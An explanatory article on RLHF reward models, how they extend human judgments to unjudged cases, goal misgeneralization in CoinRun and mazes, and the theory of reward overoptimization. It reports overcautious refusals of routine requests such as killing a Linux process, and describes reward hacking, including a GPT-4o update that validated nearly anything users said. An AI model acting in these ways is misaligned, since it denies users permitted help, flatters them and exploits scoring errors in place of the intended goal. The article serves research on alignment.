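# When a learned objective should generalize beyond the examples humans judged

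## What humans judge, what a reward model predicts, and where they part

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system when nobody can write a formula for what it should do. People look at samples of the system's behavior and say which they prefer. Developers fit a statistical model to those preferences, then train the system toward behavior the model scores highly. Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and video games. Around the time ChatGPT appeared, it was the usual way to turn a raw language model into an assistant.

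Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled learning from human feedback up to deep neural networks while asking people to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Such training can take thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to review in full. People taught a simulated robot to do backflips, which nobody had a formula for, by comparing about 900 pairs of one- or two-second clips in under an hour. The fitted reward model scored everything that people did not. Designers still have to decide how far to trust such scores and what a system should do where they are untrustworthy, and trusting them too much or too little can be a serious mistake.

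### The parts of the system

A *situation* is what the system faces when it has to act, which for a language model is the prompt. An *output* is what the system produces, such as a written answer or a robot's movement. The *policy* is the rule that picks an output in each situation, usually by giving every possible output a probability and drawing one at random. For a language model, the policy is the model itself. RLHF on language models starts from a policy that already behaves tolerably. Developers keep an unchanged copy of it, the *reference policy*, to measure how far the trained policy has moved. The *reward model* is a function that takes a situation and an output and returns a number estimating how much people would like that output in that situation.

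InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3, is old by now but shows how human judgments and a reward model are used together. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 hired contractors wrote example answers for a dataset of some 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting model became the reference policy. Second, contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt in a dataset of 33,000, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. Third, the policy wrote answers to 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model, rather than a person, graded those answers, the team subtracted a penalty for straying from the reference policy, and training pushed the policy toward higher totals.

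Training has become more elaborate since then. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the leading models of 2026 as products of many rounds of training. In mathematics and programming, the reward now often comes from a checker that verifies the answer. Where no checker exists, learned preferences still supply the reward. The last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose training is unusually well documented, combined verifiable rewards on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences.

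### Turning comparisons into scores

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than they gave absolute scores. That leaves a gap to bridge, since training needs a number for each output and the data contain only choices between pairs. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If outputs A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

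$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose a reward model gives two summaries of the same article scores of 2 and 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring summary 73 times in 100. A difference of 3 would raise that to 95 times in 100, and equal scores would make it 50. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings used to predict how often one will beat the other.

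Fitting uses the formula to infer scores from people's choices. For each judged pair, the training program takes the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice and computes a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. The penalty is 0.31 if the contractor picks the summary with score 2, and 1.31 if the contractor picks the other one. In the second case, the program shifts the model's parameters to bring the two scores closer together or reverse them. Over tens of thousands of pairs, this process produces scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

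The formula is a convenient approximation of how people judge. It implies that the chance of a mistake falls toward zero as the gap in quality widens, but people make mistakes at some steady rate even when the gap is wide. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Lambert notes that adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. Because contractors compare answers to the same prompt, one could even add a different constant for each prompt and fit the data equally well. Comparisons can therefore show that one answer is better than another without showing that either is fit to send, which matters for any system that has to decide whether to answer at all. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point themselves, and set it at the average score of the contractors'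 own demonstrations. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons kept out of training, its calibration and the behavior it leads to, rather than treating its raw score as an absolute measure of value.

Most of the trouble comes from the fact that the reward model gives a score to any output, whether it is a careful summary or a page of the same rare word repeated. You can't tell from the score whether it is based on thousands of human judgments of similar outputs or none.

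### Three meanings of "beyond"

People who say that a reward model must work beyond the examples humans judged may mean different kinds of cases, and evidence about one kind is of little use for judging the others.

The mildest case is an unjudged example of the same kind as the judged ones, such as an ordinary answer to another customer's prompt. Reward models predict fairly well here. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, fitted reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unfamiliar contractors' choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the contractors whose judgments they had learned from. The contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so there was little room for the models to do better. However, the test varied the people more than the tasks, and all the people came through the same vendors.

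*RMGAP* (2026), a more recent benchmark, varies the preferences stated in prompts. It takes four responses in different styles and has a language model write a prompt that each one suits best. For example, a terse legal definition of armed robbery is matched with a request for precision, and a chatty explanation with a request for a workshop with teenagers. A reward model should then favor the matching response. Two versions of Skywork, a family of open reward models, averaged about 70% and 65% accuracy on pairs where guessing would give 50%. Disagreement between people is a weaker explanation for these errors, since each prompt was written to fit one response. So a reward model can misjudge responses even to ordinary-looking requests when the prompt states a preference.

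During training, a policy shifts toward whatever outputs score highest, including those that score highly by mistake, so the new cases it produces are not an even sample. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that developers fit the reward model on data from the reference policy but need it to be accurate in the regions that the optimized policy favors. In InstructGPT, most of the comparisons came from models trained only to imitate, and only some came from policies already trained on the reward.

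Christiano and colleagues ran into the problem in the video game Pong. In one variant of their experiment, they collected comparisons only at the start of training and then stopped updating the reward model. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The comparisons came from a program that used the game's true score, so every judgment was right and human error played no part. But none of the comparisons included clips of later play, and the reward model had captured only part of what made play good.

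The third kind of case is one that no human could judge properly even if asked. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from the worry that evaluators of complex tasks may form false beliefs about what an AI system did and base their feedback on those beliefs. For example, someone comparing two security reviews of a large program may pick the one that seems more thorough without learning that it missed the serious flaw. Asking ten more such people yields ten more judgments with the same error. In the Pong case, by contrast, anyone who saw the endless volley could have corrected the error.

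### Taylor's three situations

In the post *what does it mean for correct operation to rely on transfer learning*, the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor offers a classification based on whether anyone could check. Transfer learning means training on one kind of problem and relying on the result for another. Taylor considers a component that must be learned from data because it is too complex to write by hand, and asks how its behavior affects the rest of the system.

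In the best situation, a learned objective generalizes beyond the judged examples only through behavior that people could test. One example is a prediction engine that forecasts how a person would answer a question after thinking briefly. Nobody will test it on every question, but people could check any one forecast by asking the person. Taylor makes "testable" precise with a thought experiment in which developers have ten candidate components, only one of them good. The component is testable if developers can use some extra resources to get something about as good as the good one. They can do this with the prediction engine by asking the person wherever the candidates disagree enough to matter, since the answers show which candidates predict badly.

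The engine might also have to predict what the person would conclude after ten weeks of reflection, when people can feasibly observe at most two, so no one will check its answer. That answer is at least analogous to ones people can check, and one may hope that an engine that does well at every length up to two weeks also does well at ten. Taylor calls this not totally hopeless, but shares the skepticism of Paul Christiano, lead author on the 2017 work, about whether learning algorithms would generalize reliably to a domain where nobody can tell if they are doing so. Taylor prefers not to rely on such generalization but allows that it may prove necessary.

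In the worst situation, the cases developers can test are not even analogous to the ones they care about. Suppose developers want a system that makes as many paperclips as possible. They have an AI build a model of the world, look inside it for the concept "paperclip", and set the system to maximize whatever they find. They can test the concept only by checking whether it predicts what photographs of paperclips look like. But they need to know whether the system's plans, perhaps for factories using technology that does not yet exist, would produce actual paperclips, and success with photographs is poor evidence of that. Taylor thinks human values raise the same difficulty, because a model may predict very well what people do and still be wrong about what they value.

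Taylor gives a criterion for separating testable cases from untestable ones, but none for how similar two kinds of behavior must be before one counts as analogous to the other. Much of the later disagreement is about that similarity. The classification does help separate how strange an output looks from whether people can judge it. A strange output found by training, like the Pong volley, is usually a testable case, because a person could have rejected it if asked. A security review that nobody can evaluate is a worse problem, even if it looks ordinary.

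### Two risks that pull against each other

*Reward hacking* means getting a high learned reward through the reward model's errors instead of by doing what people wanted. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh ones from the same task. In reward hacking, the policy learns to earn more reward even on fresh prompts, but a higher reward no longer means it is closer to the goal. Training curves can therefore look fine throughout. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it validate nearly anything a user said, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that the company's metrics had looked good during the training run.

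*Under-specification* means that the objective does not settle what the system should do. The system will still do something, depending on its earlier training or on a default that a developer picked, perhaps without much thought. Over 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English and very little concerned code. Yet Ouyang and colleagues found through informal probing that it could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, whereas GPT-3 usually needed careful prompting to follow instructions in those areas. The policy's own generalization may explain this more than the reward model's does. Still, an objective confined to the kinds of requests that humans had judged well would not have covered requests in French.

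Reducing one risk tends to increase the other because both depend on how the developer treats the same scores. Suppose the judged answers to some kind of prompt score between 0 and 3, and the policy finds two new answers that score 6, one because it is better than anything the contractors saw and the other because it exploits a flaw in the reward model. If the developer discards all scores far from the judged data, the flaw is no longer rewarded, but neither is the improvement, and on a prompt where *every* available answer is unfamiliar, the policy has no scores to guide its choice. Keeping the scores gives the policy guidance everywhere, but some of it is false. A person who looked at the two answers could still tell them apart, and a reward model that generalized better would lower both risks.

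Developers can respond in several ways, and can combine them. They can extrapolate, using the reward model's score on cases that the judged data do not support and assuming that the pattern it learned still holds. They can restrict the policy to outputs near the judged data, or lower the scores of poorly supported outputs. *Pessimism* does the latter by giving each option the lowest score that is plausible given the data. They can also collect more judgments, ideally on what the policy now produces. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) shows in theory how preference data closer to the policy's own outputs can reduce the mismatch. Collecting more judgments takes human time and requires people who are able to judge the outputs.

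The system can also abstain or refer the question to a person. To do this, it must recognize that a case is unfamiliar, and the fallback must itself be acceptable. Like any other learned behavior, declining can occur in the wrong cases. In 2023 several chat models refused to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, a routine way of stopping a program, because they gave too much weight to the word "kill". Lambert blames the training method, the developers' choices about data, and the balance they wanted between safety and other abilities.

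## How a finite set of judgments gets extended to new cases

Suppose a company collects comparisons of answers to factual questions. Its careful writers check their facts and also write at length, so in every judged pair one answer is both more accurate and longer than the other. The company fits a simple reward model that scores answers on two features, each on a scale from 0 to 3:

$$r = w_A \times \text{accuracy} + w_L \times \text{length}$$

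Suppose the better answer in each pair is one point ahead on both features, and people pick it 73 times in 100. The gap between the two scores is then $w_A + w_L$ in every pair. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only that gap, so the judgments show that the weights add up to 1, but not what each weight is.

The division between accuracy and length matters once someone writes a short, accurate answer. Such an answer might get 3 points for accuracy and 1 for length, while a rambling answer gets 1 for accuracy and 3 for length.

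| Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Predicted chance that people pick the better answer in a judged pair | Predicted chance that people pick the short accurate answer over the rambling one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −1 | 73% | over 99% |
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 12% |

All four rows fit the judged pairs equally well. A modest number of judged pairs like the new one would distinguish between them, but even a million more like the existing ones would not.

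Real reward models have billions of adjustable numbers instead of two, so many more reward functions can fit the same judgments. For any reward function that fits, another one gives the same score to every judged output and a different score to some output that nobody judged. Some differences between reward functions are harmless. Doubling every score, for example, leaves the best policy unchanged. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these from cases where two reward functions agree on everything in training but make different behavior optimal elsewhere.

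Judgments can also leave the value of a feature open because the feature never varied in the judged examples. The AI safety researcher Benjamin Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on counters holding only mugs and ingredients, and is then used on a counter with a vase. Its training is consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. A robot built on a language model would probably have already learned from text that people dislike broken vases, but that knowledge would come from the earlier training and not from anyone's judgments about coffee.

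### What picks one extension over the others

Training still produces a single reward model, and which row of the table it follows depends in large part on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. An ordinary reward model is a language model with an added step that multiplies each number the model computes for a prompt and an answer by a weight, then sums the results into a score. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that when those numbers stay fixed and training adjusts only the weights, each judged pair raises the score of an unjudged answer to the extent that the answer's numbers align more with those of the preferred answer than with those of the rejected one.

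If both weights in the two-feature example start at zero, every judged pair pushes them by equal amounts, because the answers differ equally on both features. Training therefore ends in the third row of the table, where the predicted chance that people pick the short accurate answer in the new comparison is 50%. If the pretrained model instead represents length on a scale three times as large, then with the same judgments each push on the length weight is three times as big, and the score multiplies that weight by a number three times as big. Length ends up with nine times the influence of accuracy, 0.9 against 0.1, and the predicted chance falls to 17%.

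Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models trained on the same preference data can favor different answers depending on which pretrained model they were built from. They had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had used the same preference data to train two reward models, one on Google's Gemma and one on Meta's Llama. The Gemma version gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". The researchers then trained their own pairs with identical data and settings, and again the Llama models favored words about individual achievement while the Gemma models favored words about relationships.

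More judgments helped, but the team needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma much, and both still differed from a third family, Qwen. One-word answers to grand questions are far from what most preference data cover, so the effect on ordinary requests may be smaller, though how judgments extend to new cases matters most for unfamiliar requests.

Training also favors simple solutions. In a simplified setting with one-word answers, Razin and colleagues prove that an ordinary reward model learns to rank new answers the same way as the smallest set of weights that ranks every judged pair correctly by a fixed margin. "Simple" here means having small weights on the network's existing features, which may differ from what a person would call simple. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between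 a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. The training did not favor color over shape, so the preference came from the network and the learning algorithm.

A goal can also be easier to learn because the agent achieves it more often. In another of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and it trained on levels where keys were scarce. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless.

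The post *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* applies this reasoning to honesty. A system trained on human ratings could learn to favor statements that match its own beliefs, or statements that match what the user believes. The post argues that the two rules are about equally complex, and that the second predicts ratings better because people sometimes reward a falsehood they believe. This is a thought experiment about a reward predictor trained from scratch. A reward model that starts from a language model has already been trained on a great deal of human writing about honesty, which could make either rule more likely to be learned.

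The mix of training cases matters too, even when a system can do well on all of them. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a language model that could follow either of two policies, each suited to a different version of the same questions. Training rewarded the model on only one version. Its accuracy rose on that version and fell to 0% on the other, and measurements showed that it had switched almost completely to one policy. The reward had selected a policy that refused or failed on the other version, because none of the rewarded cases penalized those failures.

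### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on this problem uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns reward only by reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agent still ran and jumped well, but it generally went past the coin to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

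CoinRun has no reward model, and the game's reward was correct on every level. But the policy could learn either "get the coin" or "go right" from that reward, because both earned the same amount on all the training levels. Even perfect human judgments of those levels would have left both possibilities open.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the coin mattered little. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with a randomly placed coin. A script that only cycled through rightward moves got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The researchers think the agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and pits.

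Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of one agent, trained together on the same levels, had extended the same reward in different ways, both wrong. The policy, which chose moves, had learned to "go right". The estimator predicted how much reward would follow from each position. When they made the wall at the end passable, the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times that it reached the wall, although the estimator gave its highest values to positions just in front of it.

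Modest changes to the training levels produced the right generalization. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of them greatly improved the agent's behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes another replication, which spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level. The resulting agent correctly extrapolated to the other four-fifths, finding coins there although it had never seen one there in training. The amount of variation needed differs between tasks, however. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the corner of a maze, it kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

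### How well reward models judge unfamiliar cases

Razin and colleagues ran the most direct test with language models. They compared ordinary reward models, which they call *explicit*, with *implicit* ones, which score an answer by how much more likely the trained language model is to write it than the original model was. Both kinds used the same judgments, the same fitting penalty and the same six language models. The table gives the average percentage of pairs each kind ranked correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

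| Training data | Kind of reward model | Similar test cases | Same subject, different wording | Other subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General chat | Explicit | 75.2 | 66.5 | 62.1 |
| General chat | Implicit | 64.6 | 60.2 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Explicit | 97.1 | 98.8 | 50.5 |
| Mathematics | Implicit | 97.2 | 51.5 | 51.7 |

For the chat models, "different wording" means answers that GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and the other subjects were mathematics and code. For the mathematics models, it means a second set of math problems, and the other subjects were chat and code. Some test sets are harder than others, so comparing results down a column is safer than comparing them across a row.

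The explicit mathematics model was nearly perfect on new mathematical problems from a different collection but no better than guessing on anything else, so testing it only on mathematics would not have revealed this failure. The two mathematics models performed the same on familiar cases but differed by 47 points on reworded ones. A technical choice about how to compute the score therefore changed how the models extended the same judgments to new cases.

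In a smaller experiment, the same team wrote four replies agreeing with a statement and four disagreeing, and trained reward models to prefer agreement. Explicit models then ranked paraphrases of those replies perfectly, while implicit models got only about 2% right. That is far below chance, and it means the implicit models almost always scored disagreement above agreement when the wording was new.

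*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests leading reward models on new requests. About 70% of its 1,865 test cases use prompts from real users that no earlier benchmark had used. In most of the test, a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best model averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at recognizing answers that stayed on topic and 96.7% on safety, but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as answering without the letter "u". Models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench, though part of that drop comes from choosing among four answers instead of two.

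A reward model can do well or badly depending on how the test differs from the examples it was trained on. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averaged 78.4% on RewardBench 2. On *RMGAP*, where the prompts ask for particular styles, it picked the right answer out of four only 49% of the time, and none of the 24 reward models in that comparison did noticeably better. Training on some domains may also add little in others. *RM-OPD* (2026) trained a reward model in three specialist domains and tested it on ordinary chat, where its score rose from 59.43% to 60.98%.

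Learned scores for robots and software agents also generalize unevenly. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) tested a camera-based reward model for robots on new prompts, tasks and domains. Its accuracy at ranking pairs dropped by only 0.002 in one test, but fell from 0.93 to 0.51 in another. The larger drop came mainly from random movements, which achieved almost nothing but still received substantial scores. Ranking accuracy fell much less on expert movements. Such a model would be least reliable early in training, when a robot's movements are mostly random.

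Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, trained a system to predict whether an AI agent's attempt at a task would succeed. Its score is the chance that it ranks a successful attempt above a failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. The system generalized to attempts by a language model absent from training, scoring 0.795 after training on one other model and 0.835 after training on two, though it also received four successes and four failures from each new task as a guide. Adding more models to the data did not prepare it for new kinds of task. On whole benchmarks absent from training, it did no better than an untrained version.

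All these tests use outputs that nobody had selected for scoring highly, so they probably understate the errors that a policy meets in training.

### Whether broader data solves the problem

The obvious remedy is to collect judgments on more varied cases, and CoinRun suggests that a few may be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied how few. Suppose that each level gives a reward between 0 and 1, and that the right goal and the wrong goal are rewarded differently on a share $\alpha$ of the training levels. A policy that follows the wrong goal everywhere then loses at most $\alpha$ on average, which is 0.01 if the share is 1%. Training never reaches the exact optimum, so suppose that it stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average. If $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, training can stop at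 the policy with the wrong goal.

The theorem shows only that training can end with the wrong goal. In the team's experiments with three maze games, ordinary training did produce the wrong goal until about 10% of levels in two of the games, and about 1% in the third, distinguished between the goals.

The team also used an automatic adversary to find levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best achievable result, and concentrated training on those. In the game where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in a corner, every version of this method worked when 1% of levels were informative, while ordinary training needed 10%. The strongest version used a program that calculated the best achievable result exactly. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share of informative levels the team tried, down to one in 100,000.

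So a developer may need very few informative cases, if there is a way to find them. When the training levels included none, the adversary could succeed only by editing ordinary levels into informative ones. As Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, the method also assumes that the reward is correct on the rare levels. A game provides a correct reward automatically, but when the reward is learned from people, somebody has to notice the unusual case and judge it correctly.

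Plaut accepts that more varied training probably helps but doubts that it can be complete. Training cannot cover every possible situation, and because the world changes, a system will eventually meet some that could not have existed when it was trained. Adding vases to the coffee robot's training, for example, would settle how it should treat vases but not other unfamiliar objects. Better learning algorithms do not solve the problem either, because some shifts introduce an ambiguity that the training data cannot resolve.

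This reply is strongest when a new case depends on something that neither the judgments nor the pretraining data settle. It is weaker for vases, which people have written about at length, and the successes above show that knowledge from pretraining often leads to the right generalization. But the Love and Freedom results show that two pretrained models can resolve the same ambiguity differently, and the judgments alone are not enough to tell which resolution people would endorse.

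Sometimes very little extra information is enough. Armstrong and colleagues gave a proprietary algorithm unlabeled images from 50 CoinRun levels in which the coin had been moved. The algorithm produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand side, and a person chose between them by looking at an example of each. After further training on the new levels with the chosen reward, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time, compared with 59.13% for the original agent and 65.42% for an agent that pursued the average of the two candidates without a human choice. Some of the improvement over the original agent may come from the extra training. The person supplied only one bit of information, which was useful only because the algorithm had found the right two candidates.

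## Why optimizing a learned reward finds its mistakes

A reward model's errors matter more once training uses its scores to choose answers. An answer's score is its true quality plus some error. An answer can score highest because it is good, because the error favors it, or both, so the highest-scoring answer is usually overrated even when the errors average zero across all answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to overestimate the item's value and pay too much.

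The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes n outputs for a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad but scores above all others, and the reward model ranks the rest perfectly. Given two random outputs, this reward model picks the better one about 99.8% of the time. But the bad output is selected whenever it appears among the n, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^n$. To see the effect on quality, let the quality of the ordinary outputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the bad output have a quality of −3.

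| Samples (n) | Chance that the bad output wins | Average true quality of the winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.7 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | −3.0 |

At 100 samples, the correct rankings still outweigh the flaw, but at 1,000, the average result is worse than taking the policy's first answer.

Reinforcement learning can find the reward's mistakes faster than best-of-n. Best-of-n chooses among the reference policy's samples, so a flaw that the reward overrates and that appears in one of every 1,000 samples stays that rare. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely and then samples again. A run that draws 512 answers per step would at first sample the flaw about once every two steps, and each occurrence would make the next one more likely.

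### Which errors do harm

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every score is harmless. Errors at the top of the ranking do matter. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares several patterns of error in a theoretical model. When the reward was wrong about the best responses, the policy could look acceptable near the reference policy, but its win rate collapsed as it moved away. When the reward ranked the top 10% of responses correctly and was wrong about the rest, the policy still came close to the best possible win rate at a moderate distance from the reference policy.

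An overrated output can hinder training even if it doesn't get the top score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a poor output that is common at the start of training and gets a middling score, slightly above the policy's current average. Training can drift toward that output and stall near it, which delays improvement.

Ordinary accuracy tests weight errors by how often they occur in the test data, so a rare error among the highest-scored outputs hardly affects the result. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call the outcome an error-regret mismatch, in which the reward model has low error on the data but the policy trained on it has high regret, meaning it falls far short of the best available policy. They prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret even in the worst case. But for any fixed error a developer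 accepts, some data distributions allow the mismatch.

### Thin tails and heavy tails

How much harm selection does also depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose that quality and error are independent and that each follows a bell curve, also known as a Gaussian distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that true quality is then, on average, a fixed share of the score (measuring both from their averages):

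$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

If true quality and the reward model's error have equal variance, quality makes up half of the selected answer's score on average. With standard deviations of 1, the best of 10 samples scores about 2.2 and has a true quality of about 1.1. The best of 1,000 scores 4.6 and has a quality of 2.3, compared with 3.2 if the reward model were perfect. Selecting from more samples therefore still improves quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this result to Gaussian errors that are correlated with quality. True quality still rises in proportion to the score, as long as quality varies more than the error does.

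The result changes if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose quality still follows the bell curve, but the chance that the error exceeds x is $1/x^3$ (for x above 1). A quality above 10 then occurs about once in $10^{23}$ outputs, and an error above 10 occurs once in 1,000. Nearly every output that scores above 10 therefore does so because of error, and its quality is close to that of an output picked at random. Beyond some point, stricter selection loses the quality that milder selection gained. Outputs scoring above 4 average about 1.1 in true quality, those above 10 about 0.3, and those above 100 about 0.03.

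Developers usually guard against reward errors by penalizing the *KL divergence* between the trained policy P and the reference policy Q:

$$D_{KL}(P \| Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence of a policy P from a reference policy Q is zero when the two are identical and grows as P puts weight on outputs that Q rarely produces. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that limiting KL divergence cannot rule out hacking when the reference policy's scores have a heavy tail. In that case, for any average score, however high, and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches that score while staying within the limit.

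Their proof constructs one. Take a high threshold t and raise the total probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. The average score rises by at least about c, because outputs worth at least t now appear with probability c/t. If the reference policy produced them with probability p, the KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t} \log \frac{c/t}{p}$$

and with a heavy tail this shrinks to zero as t grows.

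In the $1/x^3$ example, with c = 10 and a threshold of 1,000, the construction raises the chance of an extreme output from one in a billion to one in 100. The average score rises by about 15, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, the average score rises by the same amount, and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. If scores followed a bell curve instead, raising the chance of a score above 1,000 to one in 100 would require a divergence of about 5,000 nats. The new policy writes the same answers as the reference policy at least 99% of the time, so if the extreme scores come from error, people benefit very little from the extra reward.

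The theorem establishes that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty, the reward and the KL divergence will more likely both grow large. They also show that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality rises without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty. This is because the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$. Since the score is quality plus error, this factor is the product of a quality factor and an error factor. If quality and error are independent, the quality factor raises quality regardless of the error factor.

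The team then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores on 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, and a search for inputs that would fool the reward model found nothing dangerous. A policy that used the best such input 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points of reward while adding more than 13 nats of KL divergence. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

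### Errors that depend on the output

Light-tailed, independent errors can't explain why true quality falls in experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence fails, and their own counterexample needs no heavy tails at all. Outputs with a quality between −1 and 1 get Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get none, so the errors average zero at every level of quality. An output can score above 10 by having a quality above 10, which almost never happens, or by having a middling quality and an error of at least 9, which is rare but vastly more common. However high the score climbs, average quality never gets past 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It is actually 1, because middling outputs near the upper end need the smallest error.)

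Large errors can also occur mostly on low-quality outputs, as in one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, where quality falls to its minimum as the score rises.

A reward model that extrapolates can easily produce errors of this sort. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned to favor length, although longer answers stop being better past some point. The error is small near the judged data but grows with every added paragraph, and training keeps rewarding the policy for adding more.

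Khalaf and colleagues prove that under best-of-n and some related methods, true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) derives a more extreme result for a theoretical agent that maximizes a learned reward. If the agent is capable enough, it causes a catastrophe unless the learned reward carries an astronomical amount of information about the true one. If designers constrain the agent's capabilities enough, it can do better than the status quo. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law.

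### The overoptimization curve

Measuring how true quality falls as a policy is optimized against a learned reward takes many human judgments, which are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the true quality. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and then optimized policies against the proxies. As optimization continued, the proxy scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell.

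Two formulas fit the gold scores well. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they are

$$R_{\text{best-of-n}} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models. α describes the gain per unit of distance near the start, and β describes how quickly that gain shrinks. In the best-of-n formula, the total gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and is back at zero when d is 5.

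For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so 1,000 samples amount to only 5.9 nats. The team chose its formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to get the same improvement, so a given KL divergence does not represent the same amount of optimization under both methods.

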